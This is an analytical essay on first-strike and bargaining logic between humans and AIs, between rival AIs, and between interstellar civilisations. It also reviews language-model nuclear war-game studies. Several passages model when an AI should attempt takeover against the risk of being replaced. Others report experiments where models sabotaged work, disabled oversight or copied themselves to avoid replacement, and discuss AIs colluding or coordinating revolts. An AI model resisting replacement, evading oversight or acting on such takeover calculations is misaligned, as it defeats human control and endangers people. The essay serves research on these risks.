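Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade favours peace. Salib and Goldstein cite less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had traded in the past, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and fought anyway. And in all these cases, neither side could copy itself or do without the other's labour.

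### Would a stronger AI respect the bargain?

Humans would grant these rights while they still controlled the courts and police. If the AI later became much stronger, the law could not force it to keep paying humans or to respect their property, so the bargain would last only as long as the AI gained from it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI able to conquer humanity might still do better by trading. Their main reason is **comparative advantage**: a producer can gain from trade even with a partner who is worse at everything. Suppose that in an hour the AI can make 100 designs or 10 repairs, and a person can make one design or one repair. The AI gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades five designs for a repair, both gain.

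The example compares trading with leaving the other side alone, but a much stronger AI could also take what humans own. If the land and electricity that support one person could run a machine that makes five repairs an hour, the AI might gain more by taking them than by trading. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would do little good once humans' comparative advantage ran out, though they expect this to take longer than many people think.

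Trade could also contribute to the power shift. Salib and Goldstein argue that it avoids the usual trap of a rising and a declining power because both sides become richer. But one side's chance of winning a war can rise only if the other's falls. If the AI turned its share of the gains into military power faster than humans did, humans would become the weaker side while getting richer. They would then have a reason to attack early, like any declining power.

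To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would give the AI rights only as long as it doesn't use its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They also oppose giving AIs rights to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities private. These restrictions could preserve the balance for a while, but they bring back the disputes over self-improvement and off-switches. A court could enforce the restrictions only while humans could still overpower an AI that ignored them.

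### When would an AI act?

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to improve themselves and behave in other potentially harmful ways unless their designers prevented it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these tendencies are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of doing so. A lower chance of success makes an attack less dangerous and gives the AI less reason to attack.

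Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to an AI, a failed attack is worth 0, and peaceful cooperation is worth 0.3. The AI does better by attacking only if its chance of success is above 30%. If humans make cooperation worth 0.6, that threshold rises to 60%. Humans can therefore reduce the danger by making peace more attractive as well as by making an attack harder.

An AI that is becoming stronger would normally wait before trying to take over, but waiting gives its owner time to replace it. Suppose cooperation offers the AI nothing, and a takeover attempt has a 10% chance of success now and a 50% chance next year. If the AI has a 30% chance of being replaced before then, waiting gives it a 35% chance of success (0.7 × 0.5), so it waits. If it has a 90% chance of being replaced, waiting gives it only a 5% chance (0.1 × 0.5), so it does better by acting now. The two choices are equally good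 when the chance of replacement is 80%.

| Chance of replacement within the year | Value of waiting | What the AI does | Chance that it takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.35 | Waits | 35% |
| 60% | 0.20 | Waits | 20% |
| 90% | 0.05 | Acts now | 10% |

Frequent replacement can thus provoke an early attempt and still leave humans safer, because it makes the AI act while it is weak. This conclusion doesn't account for the harm from a failed attempt, which might be severe.

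The example also assumes that the AI gains nothing if its successor takes over. If it thinks the successor may share its goals, it has less reason to hurry. With a 90% chance of replacement, it waits if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the successor will share its goals and be just as able to take over. Humans could discourage early attempts by keeping each new model similar to the last, but this would also pass on any dangerous goals.

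### Deals with early AIs

Shulman proposed building AIs whose demands humans could satisfy with few resources. An AI that could get 90% of what it wanted from one small data centre would attack only if it was more than 90% sure of success. He also proposed that humans commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI could get by cooperating and what it could get by force.

More recent proposals apply this idea to AIs that are still too weak to be confident of taking over. In *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggest rewarding an AI that secretly has its own goals for revealing that it has them or for helping to make later AIs safe. The AI would give up a small chance of taking over in return for a better chance of getting part of what it wants.

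In the timing example, suppose humans offer the AI something worth 0.3 and it thinks they are 50% likely to deliver. The offer is then worth 0.15 to the AI. An AI with a 90% chance of replacement should accept, because its best alternative is worth 0.10. An AI with only a 30% chance of replacement should refuse even if it trusts humans completely, because waiting is worth 0.35. Humans therefore have to offer more to AIs that can wait than to those with a strong reason to act at once.

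Such a deal avoids part of the problem with long-term rights, because the AI delivers its side now, for example by revealing a hidden flaw, and humans pay later. That way, humans don't have to trust a promise from a being that may become much stronger than they are. The AI still has to trust humans, who could delete it once they had what they wanted. Under present law it cannot own the payment or sue for it, and it may suspect that the offer is only a test. A company could make the offer more believable by placing money with an independent trustee, storing the AI's files so that it could be restored, and building a record of keeping smaller promises. Humans would also need a way to check what they had bought, since an AI might confess to a minor fault to hide a serious one.

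### Fighting before the AI exists

In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis argues that the first strike would come before machines with godlike intelligence exist. He calls these machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects", and he calls the people who want to build them Cosmists and their opponents Terrans. In his scenario, the Terrans cannot wait to see how artilects behave, because by then nobody could defeat one, so they have to attack the Cosmists before the machines are finished. The Cosmists can foresee this, which gives them a reason to arm themselves or strike first. De Garis predicted that the war would kill billions of people.

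The Terrans reason like a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly, except that they fear extinction instead of subjection. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 and a war that killed a quarter of humanity counts as 25, then to justify war they would need to think it had more than a 25% chance of averting extinction that would otherwise happen. Someone who also counted all future generations would accept a much smaller chance. De Garis's scenario also requires the two camps to control separate armed forces and to find no other way to settle the question. In a single country, the Terrans could try to pass a ban, though it would be less useful if the Cosmists could build an artilect secretly or abroad.

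In *The Problem of Superintelligence* (2019), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that efforts to control a superintelligence could help cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. He thinks the likely problem is political, in that humans and the machine could hurt each other and would have to find a way to live in peace. An off-switch that humans regarded as a precaution could look to the AI like preparation for an attack. Totschnig's argument is strongest when both sides are vulnerable. If the AI had little to fear from humans, it would have less reason to attack them in self-defence, but also less reason to make peace on terms they could accept.

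### Would there be two sides?

All these arguments assume that an AI would have goals that last long enough to be worth a war. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that their developers planned to replace them with systems with different goals. Some introduced subtle errors into their work, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy themselves to another computer. These results show that AIs can resist replacement when it conflicts with a goal they are pursuing. But some of the experiments gave the AI its goal in the task instructions. The experiments don't show that an AI would keep one goal across millions of separate conversations, or that it would sacrifice anything for a goal it could reach only years later.

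The models also treat AIs as a single player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for many copies of one system, if the copies share goals and can coordinate. Different systems might have to build something like a government first. Goldstein imagines them starting with labour strikes against companies that use AI workers, then pooling money for research, and later creating a police force to protect one another. He adds that AIs could fight a civil war without being well organised. But each AI that joined a revolt would risk deletion, and might do better to report the plan to humans for a reward.

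Even if AIs acted together, they would not necessarily be at war with humans. Suppose hundreds of AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another cooperated to cheat on a test. This would show that many AIs can coordinate without permission. But they might share a goal only because they were all taking the same test, and that goal would not require them to disempower anyone or survive past the test.

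Humans are also divided. An AI that one company wanted to replace could offer its services to a competitor, and an AI that one government wanted to destroy could seek protection from another. A government that feared a rival state more than it feared the AI might accept. The AI would then have an option other than fighting everyone at once, but humans could lose their best chance to stop it while they were still united and stronger. Salib and Goldstein point out that two groups of people could also come into conflict through AIs that obeyed them perfectly, even if no AI was hostile to humanity.

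## Would two advanced AIs fight, bargain or merge?

Whether an AI has escaped human control or still serves a government, its most dangerous rival might be another AI. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that such rivalry would lead almost any self-improving AI to build military power, even one designed to help people. Other writers think two AIs could avoid war more easily than states can, because they could inspect each other's code or build a joint successor. Nobody has seen two AIs in this position, so both views rest on reasoning about goals and on bargaining theory. The nearest thing to evidence comes from experiments in which language models play the leaders of rival countries.

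### Why an AI with rivals might arm itself

Turchin and Denkenberger use "military" broadly, for anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation. The term covers hacking tools as well as missiles.

1. An AI has goals without limits in space or time, or at least goals that cover the whole Earth, such as protecting everyone alive.
2. Other AIs, states or people want the same resources for something else, or could stop the AI from reaching its goals.
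3. The AI therefore needs power over these rivals, including rivals that don't exist yet.
4. Getting that power takes weapons in the broad sense, so the AI builds them whatever its final goals are.

They add that an AI that refused to arm would lose to an armed one. The remaining AIs would all pursue military goals and might never stop, since an AI can always imagine another enemy.

The third step is the weakest, because an AI could also deal with a rival by trading with it. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 2016 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which rational agents cooperate as long as cooperation gains them more than force would, and accept that an AI might arm itself only to bargain better. The argument therefore gives AIs a reason to arm, but they would need a further reason to attack.

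It also leaves out AIs with modest goals. Turchin and Denkenberger think such AIs would have little effect on world events, but an AI with no ambitions of its own could still run a great power's defences.

### Speed of growth and number of rivals

Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams each built a self-improving AI at a random moment within the same year, the second AI would appear about eight hours after the first. With ten teams, the gap would be about a month. They concede that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence. A team that heard of a rival's launch might also launch its own system before it was ready, which would shorten the gap.

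An eight-hour lead matters more the faster the AIs grow. By the lag formula used earlier, an AI that doubles its capability every four months would be about 0.2% more capable than a follower eight hours behind, while one that doubles every hour would be 256 times as capable.

If AI capability grows very fast, one AI may overwhelm the others before they can resist, perhaps without conventional weapons. If it grows slowly, many AIs could end up with similar power. Turchin and Denkenberger expect these AIs to gather into two camps, as voters and customers often do, though they note that China stayed largely independent of both Cold War camps. They also expect slow growth to produce more destructive weapons, because AIs that are nearly equal can't easily take each other over by subtle means.

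They worry most about a young AI with many rivals. It would be short of time and not yet superintelligent, so it might choose a simple, brutal plan, such as provoking a nuclear war among humans to stop new AIs from appearing. They acknowledge that this would make sense only for an AI with its own energy supply and a safe location. An AI that depended on ordinary power stations and chip factories would destroy what it needed to survive.

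Even two AIs built to help people might arm against each other if each suspected the other of lying about its goals. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a truce in which both prepare for war, and compare the danger to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which computerized trading helped to cause. After years of stability, the two AIs could start attacking each other within minutes or even milliseconds. Schelling's reciprocal fear would still push each side to strike first, but no one would have time to find out that an alarm was false.

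### A joint successor

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, Wei Dai (2008) applied this choice to AIs. Trade brings continuing costs, such as enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of these, but the new company's managers may serve themselves instead of the owners. AIs could merge without that problem by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only once, while they built it. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and suggested that any society of AIs might merge into one.

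Suppose the first AI has a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. If they fight, the first AI expects to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original resources, and the second expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If they instead merge into a successor that spends 70% of the resources on the first AI's goals and 30% on the second's, they get 0.70 and 0.30, so both do better than by fighting.

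Many other deals would also be better than war for both sides, but after a complete merger neither AI would have the separate means to break the agreement. A merger would therefore remove the commitment problem that makes power shifts dangerous.

The 70 and 30 have to be shares of resources. A weighted average of goals, which is what Dai proposed, can give a very different result. Suppose the first AI wants as many paper clips as possible, the second wants as many staples as possible, and both cost the same to make. A successor that values a paper clip at 0.7 and a staple at 0.3 will make only paper clips. The second AI would get nothing and would rather fight for 0.24. (The average gives exactly a 70 to 30 split if the value of output to each AI rises with its logarithm, so that each extra item matters less.)

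Dai (2008) wrote in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two AIs, both rational by the standards of decision theory, may refuse to merge into a rational AI yet agree to merge into an irrational one. For example, if both want a prize that can't be divided, they might accept a successor that awards it by tossing a weighted coin, but a rational successor would pick the outcome it valued more.

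In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He added that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't. If the US and Chinese governments can each switch off their own AI, the two AIs can't give everything to a joint successor unless both governments agree, and the governments would then face the commitment problem themselves. Merging is easiest for AIs that have already escaped human control, and their successor would have no particular reason to give humans a share.

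### How a merger could fail

**The code may be false.** Turchin and Denkenberger object that an AI could show its rival one program and run another. Dai's proposal partly answers this objection, because both AIs would watch the successor being built. But each would also have to check that the other had handed over everything. An AI that kept a secret copy of itself and a few weapons could attack once its rival had disarmed. Ruling that out could mean searching the whole world, a much larger task than checking one new machine.

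Suppose that an AI that is cheated in this way ends up with nothing, and let f be the chance that the other AI is cheating. The first AI should merge if (1 − f) × 0.70 is more than 0.56, and the second if (1 − f) × 0.30 is more than 0.24. Both conditions hold when f is below 20%, which is the share of resources that war would destroy. The threshold equals that share whatever the odds of victory, as long as the split matches them. If war would destroy only 2% of resources, each AI would have to be more than 98% sure that the other wasn't cheating before it merged.

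**Strength may be hidden.** The AIs in the example agree about who would probably win. If the second has a weapon the first doesn't know about, they may disagree so much that no split satisfies both. The same can happen between states or between humans and an AI.

The second AI could prove its strength by showing the weapon, but the first might then build a defence against it. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, by Jesse Clifton, describes a possible solution in which each AI makes a copy of itself, and the copies inspect each other and send back only the information needed to reach a deal, such as the odds of victory. AIs that can prove their strength without exposing secrets may not need this. The strongest would gain by proving its strength, the next strongest would then do the same to avoid being mistaken for a weaker one, and so on, until the others would take silence as a sign of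 weakness.

Inspection through copies requires a meeting place that neither side has bugged, so the two sides still face the problem of verification. Clifton also thinks that very complex AIs may find it hard to disclose how willing they are to fight, because the only way to find out might be to run computationally intensive simulations of what they would do.

**A fast-growing AI may prefer to wait.** Suppose the first AI's chance of winning will rise from 70% to 85% within a month. It gets 0.70 if it merges now and can get 0.85 if it waits. The second AI would then get only 0.15, so if it foresees the change and is offered no merger, it does better by attacking today, which would give it 0.24 and the first AI 0.56. If the first AI believes its rival will attack in time with probability s, waiting is worth 0.85 − 0.29s, which is more than 0.70 when s is below about 52%.

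The first AI therefore has a reason to merge now if the second AI can see the danger and respond, and a reason to wait if its own growth is secret. Secrecy would also remove the second AI's reason to attack, unless the second AI began to suspect that growth.

Clifton thinks these problems would be worst in the early stages, when AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict but not yet design a successor or understand a rival's inner workings (essay in Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, 2022). An AI could also take so long to make itself easier to inspect that it fell critically behind.

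Training could also make a deal harder. If developers select the AIs that do best relative to their opponents, the selected AIs may be willing to accept losses to harm others. In the original example, both AIs prefer a deal to war if the first AI's share is between 0.56 and 0.76. If each AI counted half of whatever the other got as a loss of its own, that range would shrink to between about 0.63 and 0.69, and the second AI would prefer war to the 70 to 30 split.

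### Racing to make a binding commitment

Inspection and binding promises cannot remove every cause of war. AIs that are good at binding themselves may commit to conflicting demands, which Clifton calls miscoordination. Researchers use the term **commitment race** for a contest in which each side tries to commit to its demand before the other does.

Suppose two equally strong AIs would each get 0.40 from a war. Either can modify itself to never accept less than 0.58. This leaves its rival 0.42, still slightly better than war. The table gives the first AI's payoff first.

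| | Second AI commits to 0.58 | Second AI stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First AI commits to 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.42 |
| First AI stays flexible | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

An AI does better by committing unless it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to commit. If each thinks the other is 70% likely to commit, both commit and they fight. This can happen even when both reason correctly, power isn't shifting, and both know who is stronger.

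An AI that sees its rival's commitment before making its own should give way, so each has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought things through. Better verification can make this worse, because a commitment influences a rival only if the rival believes it. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could lead AIs to make more threats and suffer larger losses overall.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AIs, published a broader model in June 2026. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AIs, Alice and Bob, choose **programs**, which are rules for bargaining that can depend on the other side's program. Alice might choose a program that demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Bargaining starts at a time T, when each knows the other's program.

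Before T, an AI can do three kinds of things: restrict what its program may be, open or close the channels through which it learns of its rival's commitments, and prepare, for instance by thinking longer. Alice can benefit from closing her channel, because Bob gains nothing from a threat she will never see. But Bob may close his channel for the same reason. If both then commit without seeing the other's commitments, they are back in the game above, and the outcome depends on what each guesses about the other.

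Programs that respond to each other could prevent some wars. Clifton suggests layered commitments, under which AIs whose demands conflict start a second round of bargaining instead of fighting. If that round ended in an equal split, a flexible AI would get 0.50 by making a conflicting demand but only 0.42 by accepting its opponent's demand for 0.58, so it would no longer give way. An AI that hoped to profit from demanding 0.58 would therefore have a reason to refuse the second round.

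DiGiovanni does not make the common game-theory assumption that players correctly predict each other's choices, so his model is better suited to commitment races, in which the danger comes from guessing wrongly. But he assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither AI has private information about its strength, and that there are only two AIs. He also leaves out the choices of their human developers. The model organizes the possibilities but does not estimate how likely war is.

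Making each AI loyal to its developers would therefore not prevent such a war, since two loyal AIs could still make conflicting commitments. Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that developers can't safely leave this problem to the AIs, and that developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that come later.

### Language models in simulated crises

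Early experiments used language models much simpler than the AIs in these arguments. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a war game. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of first-strike reasoning so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all, as leaders of two nuclear-armed countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's population. The two actions took effect at the same time. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to simulate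 accidents.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The next table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

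#### Deadlines

Deadlines seemed to change behaviour a lot. In the nine games without one, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In the 12 games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game it played and won six of its eight games. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split between wins and losses at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

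A game that ends on a fixed turn also gives a player a reason to attack on the last turn, because the victim cannot retaliate afterward. A real country could still retaliate the next day. Payne's result may therefore reflect how models treat the end of a game more than how they respond to a closing window of opportunity.

#### Fear of a first strike, and shifting power

In the first-strike scenario, the instructions said that the opponent might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in this scenario by the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario, wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate. Because the instructions had largely established that striking first was sensible, the more notable result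 is that a model sometimes held back.

Other scenarios set a rising power against a declining one. In all of these games, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance shifted, and counts this as support for power transition theory. But when Claude played the rising side, it cited an instruction that the opportunity might not come again, whereas in Fearon's model a rising side should want to wait. The balance also didn't shift as the scenario described, because under Payne's rules forces changed only through losses in combat. The models were repeating a familiar argument for acting before an opportunity passes, more than they were responding to an actual shift in power.

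The scoring also rewarded aggression. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and none of the victory conditions depended on the number of deaths. A model that made concessions would have lost territory, which may be enough to explain why none did.

#### A larger test

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models without such scoring. It gave eight models 151 nuclear policy scenarios in many variants, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

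The 1.9% figure is a rate per decision, so it can't be compared directly with the 95% of games in which Payne found nuclear use. Payne's two-player games lasted about 16 turns, so each contained about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The remaining gap between 45% and 95% could come from the scoring, the scenarios, the models, or the way moves in a long crisis build on earlier ones.

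Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same question agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Wording about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which may reflect what people write about that country.

### From role-play to real conduct

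A language model that plays a leader may be acting out a prediction of how such a leader would act. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, so a model's boasts of unpredictability in that role partly followed from those instructions. Payne replies that each model played both leaders, and that the three models behaved very differently when given the same instructions. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would behave outside a game as it did in one.

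*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested how much models' decisions depend on the way a scenario is presented. Nine models played a country with nuclear weapons against one without, and only the language of the instructions changed. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models also refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. An AI pursuing a settled goal of its own would presumably make the same recommendation in either language.

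Payne's players also lacked the abilities that might let advanced AIs avoid war. They could announce intentions, but could not bind themselves, read each other's code or build a successor. When two copies of Claude played each other, one used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. Neither player was told in the scenario that it faced a copy, so the result doesn't show that identical AIs can't cooperate. In a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

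These experiments are more informative about AI as an adviser to governments. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but that language models may still shape the assessments and options those humans see. A leader who asked such a model the same question twice during a crisis could get different answers.

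## Would post-human civilisations in different star systems strike first?

Two AIs on Earth could meet and inspect each other's code, but civilisations in different star systems would wait years for the answer to any question, and by then it might no longer be true. Nobody has found a civilisation outside the solar system, and no human has settled another star, so apart from a few physical limits, above all the speed of light, this subject consists of speculation, fiction and models with assumed numbers.

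### The dark forest argument

The best-known case for striking first comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). One of its characters compares the universe to a dark forest where every civilisation is an armed hunter who keeps quiet and shoots whatever he finds. The character's argument depends on four premises.

1. Every civilisation puts its own survival first.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but resources are finite.
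3. Neither side can verify the other's intentions across space.
4. A weak civilisation may make a sudden technological leap and overtake a strong one.

Finite resources give civilisations something to fight over, and unverifiable intentions allow the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. But these premises alone give a strong civilisation little reason to attack a harmless neighbour, because it could keep watch and act if the neighbour became hostile. Watching is unsafe if a sudden leap in capability could make the neighbour the stronger side before anyone noticed. The strong civilisation then has a reason to attack while the neighbour is still weak, which would be a preventive attack by a side that fears relative decline. Even proof that the neighbour was friendly wouldn't remove this incentive, since its descendants might not be.

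*The Killing Star* (1995), a novel by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski, had used similar reasoning. In it, aliens destroy almost all of humanity with projectiles travelling near light speed. They assume that any species will put its own survival first, that a species that dominates its planet will be ruthless, and that humans will think the same of them.

Both books are fiction, so their plots are not evidence of how anyone would behave. Liu's trilogy also contains a possible way out, a "cosmic safety notice", in which a civilisation shows that it is harmless by shutting itself in permanently. Whitman Cobb (2021), in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, analyses it as one of four strategies in the trilogy. In the novel, a civilisation does this by lowering the speed of light around its star, which no known physics allows. But any visible and irreversible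 limit on a civilisation's growth would remove others' fear of a sudden leap in its capability.

### What distance does to an attack

Suppose an observer sees a neighbour ten light-years away. The light is ten years old, and a projectile at 90% of the speed of light would need a little over 11 years to get there. By the time it hits, the neighbour has had about 21 years to grow since the moment the observer saw. For a distance of d light-years, a weapon at a fraction v of the speed of light, and a neighbour that doubles its power every T years, the neighbour grows in the meantime by a factor of

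**2^((d + d/v)/T)**

The table uses v = 0.9. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away. The 200 light-years in the last row comes from *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013). Korhonen calculated it as the average distance between civilisations if a million of them were spread evenly through the galaxy, and he calls a million a highly optimistic estimate.

| Distance in light-years | Time for the target to grow | Doubling every century | Doubling every decade | Doubling every year |
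|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 9 years | 1.06 times | 1.8 times | 470 times |
| 10 | 21 years | 1.2 times | 4.3 times | 2 million times |
| 200 | 422 years | 19 times | 5 trillion times | 10^127 times |

The last figure is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth at that rate would have to stop long before the weapon arrived.

The delay increases the fear because the observer has to allow for everything that may have happened since the light set out. It also makes an attack less reliable, because the target may have built defences or settled other systems by the time the projectile arrives, while the projectile will not have improved since launch. The attacker can't easily call off the attack. At ten light-years, a radio signal sent more than about 13 months after launch could not catch the projectile before impact.

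Suppose the observer has stopped growing and the neighbour appears to have a thousandth of its strength. The neighbour then needs about ten doublings to match the observer. If it doubles every year, it will already have caught up by the time the observer sees it, and it will be some 2,000 times stronger than the observer when an attack arrives. If it doubles every decade, it will catch up a century after the light the observer sees left it. An attack launched at once would arrive 79 years before that, so the observer could watch for decades before it had to decide whether to attack.

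An immediate strike therefore makes sense only in a fairly narrow range of growth rates, where the neighbour is growing too fast to wait and watch but slowly enough to hit in time. In this example, no attack can arrive in time if the neighbour doubles in less than about two years. At 200 light-years, the minimum doubling time is about 42 years. Liu's premise of a sudden leap supports attacking only if the leap comes after the weapon arrives, and an observer whose information is years old can't know when it will come.

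A projectile that arrived in time could do enormous damage. One tonne moving at 90% of the speed of light carries the energy of about 28 billion tonnes of TNT, more than four times Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear stockpile. Light from the launch would reach the target 13 months before the projectile, but it would serve as a warning only if somebody was looking at the right place. Korhonen roughly estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect the heat of a simple probe travelling at 12% of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

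### Descendants who become strangers

Most of this literature is about aliens, but the civilisations could also all come from Earth. In a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued that space colonisation would probably lead to conflict between such civilisations. Settlers would adapt to different environments and redesign their bodies and minds until they were effectively many species, with different values and ways of thinking. They would have enormously powerful weapons, and no government could keep order among them because its police might take centuries to reach a crime. Torres expected mutual suspicion to make striking first attractive, and concluded that humanity should put off colonising space.

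The political scientist Daniel Deudney reached a similar recommendation in *Dark Skies* (2020), though he was mostly concerned with the solar system. A society that can steer asteroids away from a planet can also steer them towards it, so settling space would give many groups new means of mass destruction. Deudney also expected colonies to grow apart from Earth politically and biologically. His argument applies even without the long communication delays between stars, since settlers on Mars could fight Earth despite being only minutes away by radio.

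Korhonen thinks colonies and home worlds could have the same reasons to fear each other as two alien species. He expects the most dangerous civilisation to be one that lives in a single star system but can already send probes to others. A few impacts could end it, so its leaders might strike out of fear even if they wanted nothing their neighbours had.

Post-human civilisations with a shared origin would know each other's history and much of each other's technology, so a sudden leap by one would be less mysterious to the others than a leap by aliens. But silence would not protect them as it protects Liu's hunters, because everyone would have records of where the first ships went, and settlers who wanted to hide would have to move.

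### Formal models of the strike

In a 2024 model by Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy, a strong civilisation may attack a neighbour if it expects the neighbour to overtake it and is unsure of the neighbour's intentions. This is close to Liu's reasoning. But Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that in the model, observations and attacks arrive instantly at any distance, and the weaker side is always completely destroyed. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that an attacker's information is out of date or that its weapon fails.

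As Dam summarizes it, Navarro and Pereau's *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* models many civilisations that all want a known planet destroyed, though each would rather another attacked it and bore the loss. The chance that at least one of them fires approaches 1 − c/v as their number grows, where c is what a civilisation loses by attacking and v is what it gains from the planet's destruction. If the loss is a tenth of the gain, that chance approaches 90%, even though each civilisation is very unlikely to fire. The result assumes that they all want the planet destroyed, which is the point in dispute.

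Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, examined sixteen earlier treatments of first strikes and found that ten assumed a known set of players. In space, a civilisation could not be sure it had found all the others nearby. Dam asks how reliable the best choice between two known civilisations remains when undetected ones may be watching.

In Dam's main example, a civilisation faces a neighbour it knows will attack in every round. The civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving a round in which nobody attacks it. An attack by the neighbour destroys it 99% of the time, and its own strike destroys the neighbour 90% of the time. Over three rounds, it survives to the start of 2.63 rounds on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of 0.72 rounds from striking.

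A stranger might punish the strike, or might destroy the aggressor and protect a civilisation that had held back. In this example, such a stranger could make holding back better by up to 0.90 of a round. Striking is therefore certain to be the better choice, whatever else the civilisation believes about strangers, only if it puts the chance that one will act at no more than

**0.72/(0.72 + 0.90)**

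which is about 45%. In a game with two hundred later rounds, the limit drops to about 4%.

This proves only that some beliefs about strangers would make striking wrong above the limit, and that a civilisation with no information about strangers can't rule those beliefs out. The limit drops to 4% only if strangers can protect others almost perfectly, and it stays near 47% if they never help. Dam doesn't recommend restraint either, because an argument for leaving a neighbour alone also depends on what strangers might do. In one example, a strike makes the striker safer because it attracts a weak enemy, and a much stronger enemy, seeing that the striker may already be gone, attacks somebody else.

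### Does space favour the defender?

In a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two civilisations that each occupy a galaxy. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, and both sides have already invented every useful technology. Attackers would have three kinds of weapon.

**Lasers** arrive without warning because nothing can travel faster than the beam. A civilisation that could combine the power of all its stars could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker has to aim using information about the target's position that is millions of years old. Planets and stars move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that keeps changing course could be almost anywhere.

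**Relativistic projectiles** can carry sensors and correct their aim on the way. Since they are slower than light, a defender who sees the launch has a quarter of a million years to prepare. A slight push from a laser while the projectile is still far away is enough to make it miss, and this takes far less energy than the attacker spent on the launch.

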